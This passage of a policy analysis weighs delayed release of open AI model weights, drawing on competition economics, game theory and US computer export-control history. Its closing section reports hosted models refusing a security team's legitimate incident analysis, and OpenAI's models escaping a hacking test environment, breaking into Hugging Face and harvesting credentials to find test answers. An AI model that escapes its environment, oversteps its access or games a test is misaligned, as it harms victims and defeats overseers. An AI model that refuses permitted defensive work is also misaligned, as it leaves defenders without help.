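A rival may have built its substitute from the developer's own model. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. If so, the company in the example is withholding the weights while selling the answers its rival needs to catch up. Waiting longer to publish would not prevent this, but making the hosted model harder to copy might. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports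 that Anthropic introduced such measures in October, including one that stops users from altering the record of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning.

Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, considers the campaign against distillation largely an attempt by Anthropic to have the government protect its business. He points out that outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview even during its most restricted trial. In his view, a company with a truly dangerous model shouldn't offer it through an API that customers can query directly. That view is a problem for any plan to begin a delayed release with a public hosted service.

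### How other developers might respond

One developer's decision can also change what others do. By waiting, a company avoids giving its rivals a finished model to build on. It also avoids giving them an excuse to weaken their safeguards, which some companies' safety rules allow once a competitor has released a similar model without those safeguards.

However, early publication could weaken the incentive to race. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* describes a closed company whose revenue depends on how much better its model is than the best free one. Suppose customers value its current model at 60 points, the new one it could train at 80, and the best open model at 50, and each point of lead earns the company $1 million a month. If no new open model comes out, training the better model would earn an extra $240 million over a year (20 points for 12 months).

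Suppose someone publishes a 70-point model after four months. From then on, the company's old model earns nothing and its new one leads by only 10 points. Training the new model is worth $160 million (20 points for 4 months and 10 points for 8), a third less than before.

A delay can remove this effect. If the model released after four months is outdated and worth 55 points, the company loses five points of its lead whether or not it trains a new model, so the new model is still worth an extra $240 million. In this simple example, an open model weakens the incentive to race only if it beats what closed companies are already selling. The example leaves out the possibility that a company whose only product has just become worthless may race harder, because it would otherwise go out of business.

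*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a more extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its research findings immediately, so none can pull ahead or gain by hurrying. In its example with three laboratories, the share going into research is 0.33% if only the contest between them is removed, and 0.06%, the level they would choose together, if they share everything. If the laboratories keep some research private, they again have a reason to speed up, and sharing among domestic laboratories would also require a limit on foreign access. The result therefore gives a single company little reason to publish alone, and it concerns research findings, which reveal more than weights do.

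### The money left in an ageing model

A company that delays must also consider what it can still earn from the model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models by changing one line of text. The typical frontier model lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and three quarters within twenty. After a year, it had about 4% of its initial share. Newer models from other companies took four fifths of the lost share.

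By one estimate, a model's share falls by about 7% a week. At that rate, 42% of its total share over the year comes after the twelfth week, but only 14% after the sixth month. A company that publishes after six months therefore risks much less than one that publishes after three.

A model's share can fall without its income falling if the marketplace grows, and OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. Among models still on sale after a year, the typical one earned only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest developers, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that income would have fallen 67–78% if OpenRouter had grown only as fast as those developers' revenue.

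The decline also depends on what customers use the model for. A frontier model's share of use halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but doesn't fall at all in translation. Large companies that have built a model into their own systems probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, so a developer with many such clients has more reason to keep an old model closed.

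Publishing an old model can also reveal some of the ability its developer carries forward into its next models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this ability loses only about 40–50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a single version. Rivals can learn from the weights or train on the model's outputs. This may explain why xAI, after waiting a year to publish Grok 2.5, still prohibited people from using it to develop other large models.

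*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds that developers are less likely to publish a model the further it is ahead of the best open one. Developers with little to lose commercially are therefore the most willing to publish, and their delay would achieve the least. The finding also means that when one company publishes a strong model, others have less reason to keep theirs closed.

### Publishing to weaken a competitor

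For some companies, open release is a good way to compete. Giving away a model makes it harder for others to charge for a similar one, and the company can profit from what people buy alongside it, such as computing power or advertising. Lambert says Microsoft and Meta have this incentive. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes the trade-off for an established developer facing a new competitor. A more open model is cheaper for customers to adapt, and gaining experience with it gives them more reason to stay, but the new competitor can also learn from it.

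Commey points out that neither side's profits are a good guide to what is best for society. A company selling hosted access benefits from withholding the weights even if this gives defenders no time to prepare. A company that publishes to undercut a rival may ignore the harm from misuse because it falls on other people.

American companies also worry about leaving open models to China. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. The July industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that American leadership in AI depends on building a strong open ecosystem as well as frontier models. If American developers wait while Chinese ones publish, programmers will build their products around Chinese models and may not switch back.

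This is a reasonable argument for competing, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe to publish. A slightly weaker American model could win back many of these programmers without giving attackers anything new. Still, a company that delays alone bears the whole commercial cost of waiting, while everyone shares the safety benefit.

### What game theory adds

Landolt and colleagues used their game between a defender and an attacker to calculate how long a laboratory should reserve a new model for defenders. Each round represents a week. The laboratory maximises

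defenders' welfare − c × W

where W is the number of weeks it withholds the model from attackers and c is the cost of each week. They set c at 0.05, on a scale where a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw costs 1.

For Claude Mythos Preview, the best wait was 12 weeks when there was one software flaw to fix and 24 weeks when there were two. With two flaws, waiting lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The one-flaw calculation was also repeated 150 times for each of four model launches, with different estimates of the models' abilities. Some head start was better than immediate release in 80–95% of these runs, depending on the launch.

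The game has only one laboratory, though. Suppose a rival publishes an equally good model after 17 weeks. The 12-week wait would already be over, so the rival's release wouldn't affect it. With the 24-week wait, attackers would catch up seven weeks early, and the laboratory would bear the cost of a delay that no longer protected anyone. Its weekly cost of waiting would probably also rise as customers left for the rival. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work, but acknowledge that even a laboratory without rivals might wait less time than is best for society.

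In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) describe a game in which several companies race to develop a technology. The winner takes everything, and each company can share all, some or none of its work. Publishing only the weights counts as partial sharing. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no company could improve on by changing only its own. They prove that when companies choose from a fixed list of options, determining whether a non-trivial equilibrium exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

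That matters less for the real industry than it may seem, because six companies that can each publish or withhold have only 64 possible combinations of choices (2⁶), which a computer could check immediately. It is harder to know what each company would gain or lose. The game is also about how much companies share while developing the technology, so it doesn't directly address how long to keep a finished model closed.

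*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers whether competitors could agree to hold back. Everyone racing is always an equilibrium. Everyone holding back is also an equilibrium at some levels of risk, but only if competitors can detect cheating quickly enough. Cheating on an agreement to delay weights would be easy to detect, because nobody can secretly offer a model for public download. But if one company publishes early, the others can punish it or abandon the agreement, but they can't undo the release.

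### Getting several developers to wait

Suppose three rivals would each need a year on average to publish an equal of the company's model, independently of one another and with the same chance each day. The first would then do so after four months on average. With n such rivals and a delay of τ months, the average time before attackers can download either the company's model or a substitute is

(12/n) × (1 − e^(−nτ/12))

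| Rivals that would publish | Average wait for the first substitute | Effective length of a 6-month delay | Effective length of a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 3.1 months | 3.8 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3.8 months | 5.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 4.7 months | 7.6 months |
| None | No substitute | 6 months | 12 months |

With three rivals, doubling one developer's delay from six months to twelve postpones the public release of comparable weights by only about three weeks. With the delay at twelve months, persuading one rival to hold back as well adds about six weeks, and persuading the last remaining rival adds more than four months. An agreement that leaves out one capable developer therefore loses much of its value. These estimates assume that rivals' timing is independent, but real rivals learn from one another.

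A government could make everyone within its borders wait. On 12 July 2026, Lambert forecast such a rule in the United States, either a ban or an indefinite delay. He expected an open model well above GLM-5.2's level within six months, and the ban along with it. Sources were describing White House discussions of a new executive order, and he thought officials would act out of fear once an open model approached Mythos's abilities. He also expected them to raise the threshold more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because the companies selling closed models lobby more effectively. Two days later, a senior official left the possibility of action open, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

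The administration has so far taken a different course. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Trump's June order didn't compel companies to share information about their newest models. A voluntary testing scheme for closed models followed in August, and Axios reported that, under its terms, it should not restrict open models after their release. The Daily Signal (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering extending the scheme to open models. The scheme's text was still secret in October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models it covered.

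Officials also considered measures aimed specifically at Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists a trade blacklist, an official warning against using the models, and a rule that would make American hosting companies liable for security breaches. By mid-October, the government hadn't blacklisted Chinese open-weight developers over distillation, and Zhou describes a preference for narrower steps, such as limits on what public agencies may buy. No federal order banning or delaying open weights appears to have followed by early December. Lambert's six months weren't quite over, but Moonshot had already published Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are both stronger than GLM-5.2.

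In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more orderly system. He wanted an industry-funded standards body under government supervision, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Developers would give the body their frontier models up to 30 days before release to test for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. The tests would be voluntary at first. Once they had proved reliable, a model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

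Thirty days is more than twice as long as Moonshot waited to publish the weights of either of its models, but far too short to prepare most defences. The plan would help mainly by keeping models that fail the tests off the American market. Hassabis himself warned that open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear abilities within 18 months.

Amodei also wants compulsory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wrote that testing "would need to be global" to be effective, which means China would have to take part. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that companies selling closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that critics including Trump's adviser David Sacks see a risk of rules that entrench the largest developers. A testing body that relied on those developers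 for both funding and tests could face the same criticism, although Hassabis wanted independent members to hold most of its board seats.

### Can national rules work if foreign developers publish anyway?

Lambert objects to an American ban mainly because a criminal could easily use the forbidden model if China still allowed its publication. He thinks only a global agreement could limit what open models can do. Amodei similarly argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about the people he worries about, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. Commey notes that Chinese rules have limits too, since China regulates public AI services at home but can't recall copies that people have downloaded abroad.

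A national rule could still deter casual misuse. If American websites and cloud companies refused to host a model, people would have to find it elsewhere and run it themselves, which is difficult with a model as large as K3. But the rule would probably hinder a small hospital more than organised criminals.

Another option is to slow the development of foreign substitutes. Amodei favours strict limits on selling advanced chips to China and action against large-scale distillation. On 15 November, the American export-control office (BIS, 2026) announced a rule against evading chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the rule and American companies' action against distillation threatened methods Chinese developers had long relied on. If the average wait for a substitute rose from four months to ten,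 then by the formula above, the effective length of a twelve-month delay would rise from 3.8 months to 7.0. However, these measures can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

China may also choose to hold some models back. Lambert describes it as very sensitive to risk, and Moonshot says it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before publication. But the Chinese government promotes open models abroad. According to Commey, its 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for open-source communities that cross borders, so the government is unlikely to agree to a general delay. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible, because it would be in China's interest too. An agreement that covered only models that could help make such weapons would not affect most open releases, so it should be easier for China to accept.

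A national rule can also work without foreign cooperation while the country's own developers are ahead. If an American company has the only model that can design a dangerous virus, an American rule is enough to keep its weights private. The rule stops protecting people once a foreign developer publishes a model with the same ability, but until then it can give governments time to negotiate and defenders time to prepare.

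## What happened when computer export controls followed a moving frontier?

In 1991 the United States began using a speed threshold to decide which computers required special safeguards when sold abroad. It kept raising the threshold as computers improved, so a machine that was once too sensitive to sell freely to China or Russia became an ordinary export within a few years. People who want to publish model weights once the frontier has moved on are proposing something similar.

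### A limit that kept rising

Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University report, describes how the personal computer made this impractical, because factories around the world were making millions of small machines and selling them through many dealers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted its controls on the first of these machines, including IBM's PC-XT.

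The fastest computers were easier to control because only the United States and Japan made them. From 1984 the two governments kept a joint list of about ten models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, above which any computer counted as a supercomputer. Less than two years later, ordinary workstations were passing the limit. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, an employee challenged him to raise the limit.

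MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, measures how many calculations a computer's hardware could do under ideal conditions, adjusted for the length of the numbers. A calculation with 64-bit numbers counts in full, and one with 32-bit numbers counts as two thirds. The measure doesn't account for software or the buyer's intended task, so it is easy to calculate but only a rough guide to what the buyer could do with the computer.

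From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea were practically forbidden. The table shows the limit for the group in between that worried officials most, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. It draws on Goodman and colleagues' history, White House announcements and reports by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress.

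| Date | Limit for civilian buyers | Limit for military buyers | Increase for civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | 195 MTOPS | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
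| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven changes to the performance limit for computer exports since 1993, which together raised it almost a thousandfold. The limit doubled about every 13 months on average between 1991 and 2002.

By then neither industry nor government considered MTOPS a valid measure. In 2006 the government replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations with long numbers and gives more weight to vector processors, the specialised kind used in traditional supercomputers. Each trillion calculations per second counts as 0.9 on a vector processor and 0.3 on any other processor. A limit of 0.75 therefore allowed about 0.83 trillion calculations per second on vector processors, or 2.5 trillion on others.

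According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), Commerce had licensed 29 computers for sale to the countries of concern since 2002, with extensive conditions on each. Under the new limit, companies could sell 28 of them without a licence or conditions.

### When is a control still worth having?

Goodman and colleagues wrote their report for the Commerce and Defense departments while the government was reviewing the 1,500 MTOPS limit. They argued that the policy made sense only if some uses important to national security required a very fast computer, some hostile countries had the skill to pursue those uses, and the government could keep such computers away from those countries.

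Goodman and colleagues derived two limits from this. The lower one is the speed of the fastest computer that nobody can effectively control. Computers are hard to control if they are small and cheap, thousands are sold through independent dealers, and owners can add processors without the maker's help. They assumed that control was lost about two years after a model went on sale, but acknowledged that it might take only one year for some models. They also checked what Russia, China and India could build for themselves, since a limit below that level would achieve nothing.

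The upper limit depends on what people need the computers for. Goodman and colleagues asked engineers and military specialists for the least powerful computer that would be useful for each job. Many of the jobs that needed computers above the lower limit fell into two clusters. One began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included developing acoustic sensors and processing certain radar images. The other began at about 10,000 MTOPS and included detailed weather forecasts for military operations.

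| Year | Fastest computer beyond control | Next cluster of military uses | Where a limit could usefully go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 MTOPS | From 7,000 | 4,200–7,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | From 7,000 | 4,800–7,000 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | From 10,000 | 7,600–10,000 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | Neither of these clusters | Nowhere, unless new uses appear |

In 1995, a limit of 2,000 would have covered computers that the government could no longer control. With a limit of 9,000, the government would have stopped protecting uses between 7,000 and 9,000 while it still could. Any limit from 4,200 to 7,000 would have avoided both problems, and one near the top of that range would have spared companies some paperwork with very little loss of security.

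The range was temporary, so Goodman and colleagues wanted it reviewed at least once a year. They also thought the government had already lost much of its control. Most of the roughly 600 research and testing uses they examined needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and the government could no longer control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon. In 1998 a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls still viable but much weaker. It had become hard to find an extremely important use that a hostile country would probably pursue and that still needed a computer the government could control.

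The same reasoning works for model weights. The lower limit is the ability of the best model anyone can download, and the upper limit is the least ability that would make a serious harm possible. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 40 on a hacking test, and a model needs 60 to attack a waterworks by itself. A company could publish a model that scores 50, even though no open model is as good, because it still couldn't carry out the attack by itself. A strict substitute trigger would keep that model closed for no benefit. A model that scores 70 should stay closed, at least until people can download another that scores 60.

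The company would need a safety margin, though. Goodman and colleagues observed that the computing power needed for a given job tends to fall as people find better methods. Better tools could likewise let the published model attack the waterworks after all.

### Who could prove that a product was available elsewhere?

American law also had a formal version of the substitute trigger, called foreign availability. In 1977 Congress told the president not to control goods that the Soviet bloc could freely get from other countries, unless national security required it. The Export Administration Act of 1979 kept this principle, and amendments in 1985 expanded it.

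The rules are still in force. According to BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which the Commerce Department's export-control bureau applies, anyone may ask the government to lift a control on these grounds. So may the department's technical advisory committees, and the Secretary of Commerce can start an assessment without a request. An exporter who has been refused a licence has 90 days to challenge the refusal. The evidence must show four things:

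- The foreign product is of comparable quality, judged by its function, performance, service life and anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.
- The country in question can actually get it, by making it or by importing it.
- It comes from a source outside the United States.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For a hostile country, that means enough to meet its military needs.

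If the claim succeeds, the government must lift the control or grant the licence unless the president overrides the finding. A president who overrides it must negotiate with the foreign suppliers' governments to cut off the supply. Under the 1985 law, if the talks had not succeeded after 18 months, the government could no longer require a licence.

Claims rarely succeeded in the early years. By July 1987 Commerce had begun 35 assessments and finished nine, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988). Only two of the nine led the government to lift a control, on automatic saws for cutting silicon wafers and on a type of infrared detector. In three cases, including one about floppy disks, Commerce concluded that exporters hadn't needed a licence. It rejected the other four claims. A few more succeeded later that year, including one for ships' propellers.

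The finished cases took an average of 16 months, although the law envisaged 90 days, and one unfinished case had been open for 47 months. Commerce had trouble getting evidence about foreign products and was reluctant to rule against the Defense Department. Officials told GAO that Defense often disputed findings that a product was available abroad but had never disputed a finding that it wasn't.

Later rules set deadlines of four months for a decision and five for telling the claimant, which is still slow for AI. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, a ruling that took 16 months would come long after the model had become outdated. The procedure seems to have fallen out of use. In May 2026 the rules still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO members, as controlled countries. BIS's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* refers exporters to a 2014–2015 case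 involving China, after which the United States lifted its control on a type of etching machine used to make computer chips.

### Raising the limit without doing the analysis

The government didn't rely on this test when it raised the limits for computers. For the 1996 change, it relied mainly on a study by Goodman and colleagues. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised that study for offering no hard evidence that computers below its lower limit were beyond control, and for not assessing what countries such as China could do with faster computers. The assessment was missing because the American government hadn't collected the necessary data.

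Goodman and colleagues had acknowledged this second gap and asked for better data, but the government raised the limits without waiting for it. Officials also couldn't explain why they had chosen a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when, according to the study, computers twice as fast were already beyond control.

The Energy Department's analysis of nuclear uses arrived two and a half years after the decision. It found that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions. They would be much less help to a country just starting a nuclear programme, since personal computers were good enough for the simple weapons it could make.

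The number of export licences for fast computers fell from 395 in the 1995 financial year to 42 in 1997. Companies now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was especially hard in China. They sold 77 fast computers there without individual licences in less than two years. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally received 17 American computers, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

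GAO also disagreed with the Commerce Department about what "available" meant. When GAO looked for foreign sources in 1998, it found that American companies' subsidiaries dominated sales abroad. Of the three Japanese companies that competed with them worldwide, two reported no sales to the countries of concern. Those countries' own machines reached at most about 2,500 MTOPS, apart from a Chinese claim that American officials couldn't confirm.

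Commerce replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War idea, because borders had become too porous to keep computers from spreading. It preferred to consider worldwide availability, which includes American products. Its point about borders was reasonable, since a computer that someone can smuggle from a third country is available even if it is American. But if a government counts its own country's exports, each increase in the limit puts more fast computers into circulation, which helps justify the next increase. The legal test avoids this by requiring a source outside the United States. The same cycle could occur with open models if each developer cited the previous release to justify its own.

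Congress had tried to force a fuller analysis with a law passed for the 1998 financial year. It required the president, before changing the limit, to report on foreign supply, every significant military use of the computers, and what those uses would mean for national security. GAO repeatedly found the reports inadequate, including the one for the January 2001 increase, which it criticised in *Export Controls* (2001).

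The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 rested on a forecast. The president's report named ten companies and predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the companies and found that by May only Unisys was making one. Some of the others had no plans to, because they saw too little software and too few customers for such a powerful machine. Commerce hadn't done a foreign availability assessment, because the industry had already made its case informally. Defense officials said the new limit reflected the market and what the government thought it could control, not what people could do with the computers. Yet computers at or below that speed could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

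Commerce defended the government's decision, saying it had consulted the relevant agencies and allied governments, most of which wanted to abolish the controls. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but thought the conclusion was right, because a country could link many small computers into a cluster and match a controlled machine at most tasks. GAO answered that clusters were slower and harder to run, and that unrestricted exports would spare a hostile military the trouble of building one. A Defense Department study from October 2001 had also concluded that clusters weren't as good as single machines.

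The State Department was right about the direction of computing. By November 2005, clusters made up 360 of the 500 fastest computers on a widely used list. But in 2002 the forecast was at least a year early for the Itanium servers, and the government had acted as if it had already come true. A developer would make the same mistake if it published weights because it expected an open rival soon. The rise of clusters also exposed a flaw in rating computers one at a time, since buyers could combine several, and testing an AI model by itself has the same flaw.

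The argument continued in 2006, when the Defense Department said that listing every military use was impractical and that computers became obsolete within three to six years anyway. GAO replied that a computer the American government no longer found useful could still be useful to another country's military. The same point applies to an AI model that has fallen behind the frontier. GAO's reports don't establish whether the extra exports helped anyone build a weapon, so they are better evidence of how the government made its decisions than of any harm those decisions did.

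### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also extended export controls to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close partners.

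That limit, 10²⁶ operations, was about 2.6 times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ or so that Meta had used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-known open model at the time. The rule didn't restrict open weights at all. It also exempted any closed model that was less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if the closed model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If someone published the weights of a better model, the closed models it surpassed would therefore have dropped out of the controls.

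This is Goodman and colleagues' lower limit applied to AI. Controlling the private transfer of a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But the rule had no upper limit based on what people might do with the weights, so if a Chinese company had published a model with dangerous hacking capabilities, the American controls would have loosened.

The rule also couldn't have made anyone wait before publishing. A company would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to one customer in India, but it could have published the same weights worldwide without one. The administration thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time, partly because those models were less capable than the best closed ones.

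Within days, DeepSeek's release of R1 showed the weakness of the numerical limit. R1's base model has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text. A standard estimate of training computation is six times the product of these two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the limit. Yet by Raschka's count, R1 was only 130 days behind the best closed models. Like MTOPS, training computation is fairly easy to calculate but a poor measure of what people can do with the product. Comparing a closed model directly with the best open one would be better in principle, but would raise all the problems of choosing the right test.

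Nobody found out how the rule would work in practice, because on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. These objections were mainly about the limits on chips, so the withdrawal is weak evidence against tying controls on weights to the best open model.

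### Selling last year's chips

In January 2026 the Trump administration adopted a policy for chips that resembles a successor trigger. The United States had normally refused licences to sell China advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's H200. Under the new rule, it would consider case by case applications to sell chips about as powerful as the H200. The H200 had been on sale since 2024, and Nvidia was already selling a faster generation called Blackwell.

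The rule again used a performance score, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, below the new limit of 21,000. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000 and stayed above the limit. The rule also limited how fast a chip could read its memory, which matters a lot for running large models.

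The H200 was old by American standards but much better than what Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. The H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, scores about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H200's figure. A product can be a generation behind its maker's best and still give the buyer something new. A developer's old model may also give users something new if no open model has caught up with it.

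The government attached conditions that would be impossible to impose on published weights. A company's exports of a chip to China couldn't exceed half of its American sales of that chip, measured by total computing power. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they left, and the exporter had to show that American customers would still have enough.

### Computers can be counted

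These conditions are possible because a chip is a physical object. A government can license each shipment, cap the total and refuse the next order if it learns the last one went to a weapons laboratory. In the Russian case, investigators knew how many computers had arrived and who had sold them. A company that publishes weights doesn't know who has downloaded them or how many copies exist.

Tracking computers was difficult too. In 2002 American officials still had more than 700 checks to make on computers in China, where the Chinese government decided when they could visit. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was in the right place, but they could rarely tell what its owner was using it for. Still, the system could discourage a legitimate company from passing a computer on. Fast computers also needed maintenance and eventually wore out, whereas a copy of a model's weights doesn't wear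 out.

The foreign availability test also depends on quantity, which makes foreign substitutes more important for weights than they were for computers. Ten foreign computers may be too few for a country's military needs, in which case an American control is still worth having. Weights can be copied, so a single foreign release can supply everybody and make an American restriction on the same capability almost useless.

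A developer also cannot publish weights in some countries and withhold them from others, because published weights become available in every country at once. With computers, the government could require a licence for exports to China but not to Japan, which let it relax the controls gradually and watch what happened. The nearest equivalent for weights is to give selected users access before publishing them.

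A government can still control the hardware needed to run the weights. Chip restrictions can limit who uses a very large model such as Kimi K3, and on what scale, but they limit use of the smaller Muse Spark Open much less.

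## What is lost while the weights are withheld?

While a developer withholds a model's weights, people who use the model have to pay the developer's price, send it their data and accept its filters. Researchers can't look inside the model or retrain it. How much they all lose depends on which other models they can download in the meantime.

### Always a step behind

In August 2025, AI policy researcher Ben Brooks made a detailed case against holding open models back in his article *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers. OpenAI had just published gpt-oss but kept the stronger GPT-5 closed, and Meta had put off releasing its largest Llama model. He thought companies were settling on an unspoken rule that open models should stay behind the frontier.

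Brooks fears that withholding weights will lead to "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent capable AI from a few companies. With the weights, an auditor can look for hidden faults before anyone relies on a model, and specialists can adapt it to their own field. Users can also keep their data on their own machines, so their privacy doesn't depend on a company's promise.

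A delay only partly meets this objection. Each model's weights are eventually published, but by then a newer closed model has replaced it, so anyone who needs the best model always has to rent it. Being six months behind may not matter to somebody who uses AI to translate letters, but it probably will to a software company whose competitors have the newer model.

Brooks accepts that closed developers' controls reduce misuse and that nobody can withdraw published weights. But he wants firm evidence of serious harm before anyone restricts a general-purpose technology, and he points out that banks, security companies and DNA manufacturers can also prevent harm. His claim that the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage is now out of date for hacking, since the open-weight GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself.

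He suggests that governments could require outside tests before release, rather than a gap between open and closed models. Developers would share the results with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and record their reasons for publishing. The tests could also delay release briefly, but the delay wouldn't depend on whether another model had overtaken the first.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

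Companies made a similar case in July 2026 in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies signed, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

The signatories argue that open models create competition between AI developers and also between the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. Customers gain control because they can adapt a model, keep what they learn from using it and avoid being locked into one supplier. The signatories also argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They expect many teams examining an open model to find and repair more of its flaws, and they warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

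Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the letter while keeping their own strongest models closed. The two are consistent, because the letter opposes "premature restrictions" by governments and doesn't commit any company to publishing a particular model. A company could therefore sign it and still wait a year before releasing a model's weights.

The competition argument is also weaker against a delay by one company than against a delay by every capable developer. A customer who disliked American prices in July could download GLM-5.2 or, three days after the letter, Kimi K3. If every capable developer had waited a year, that customer would have had much less to choose from.

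Amodei, replying for Anthropic, agreed with much of this, accepting that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he doubted that broad access favours defenders, and he rejected the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts, which might make open models safer.

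Brooks and Amodei both support testing before publication but differ on what to assume when the results are unclear. Brooks would allow publication unless there was good evidence of an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at a lower cost. Amodei doesn't want to assume in advance that open models are either safe or dangerous.

### When hosted models refused to help

Eight days before the letter, Hugging Face had disclosed an attack that became the best-known example of a defender needing an open model. An AI agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved into several internal systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

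Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by an attacker. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading hosted models. The team had to send them real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

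The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also meant that the team didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with their refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

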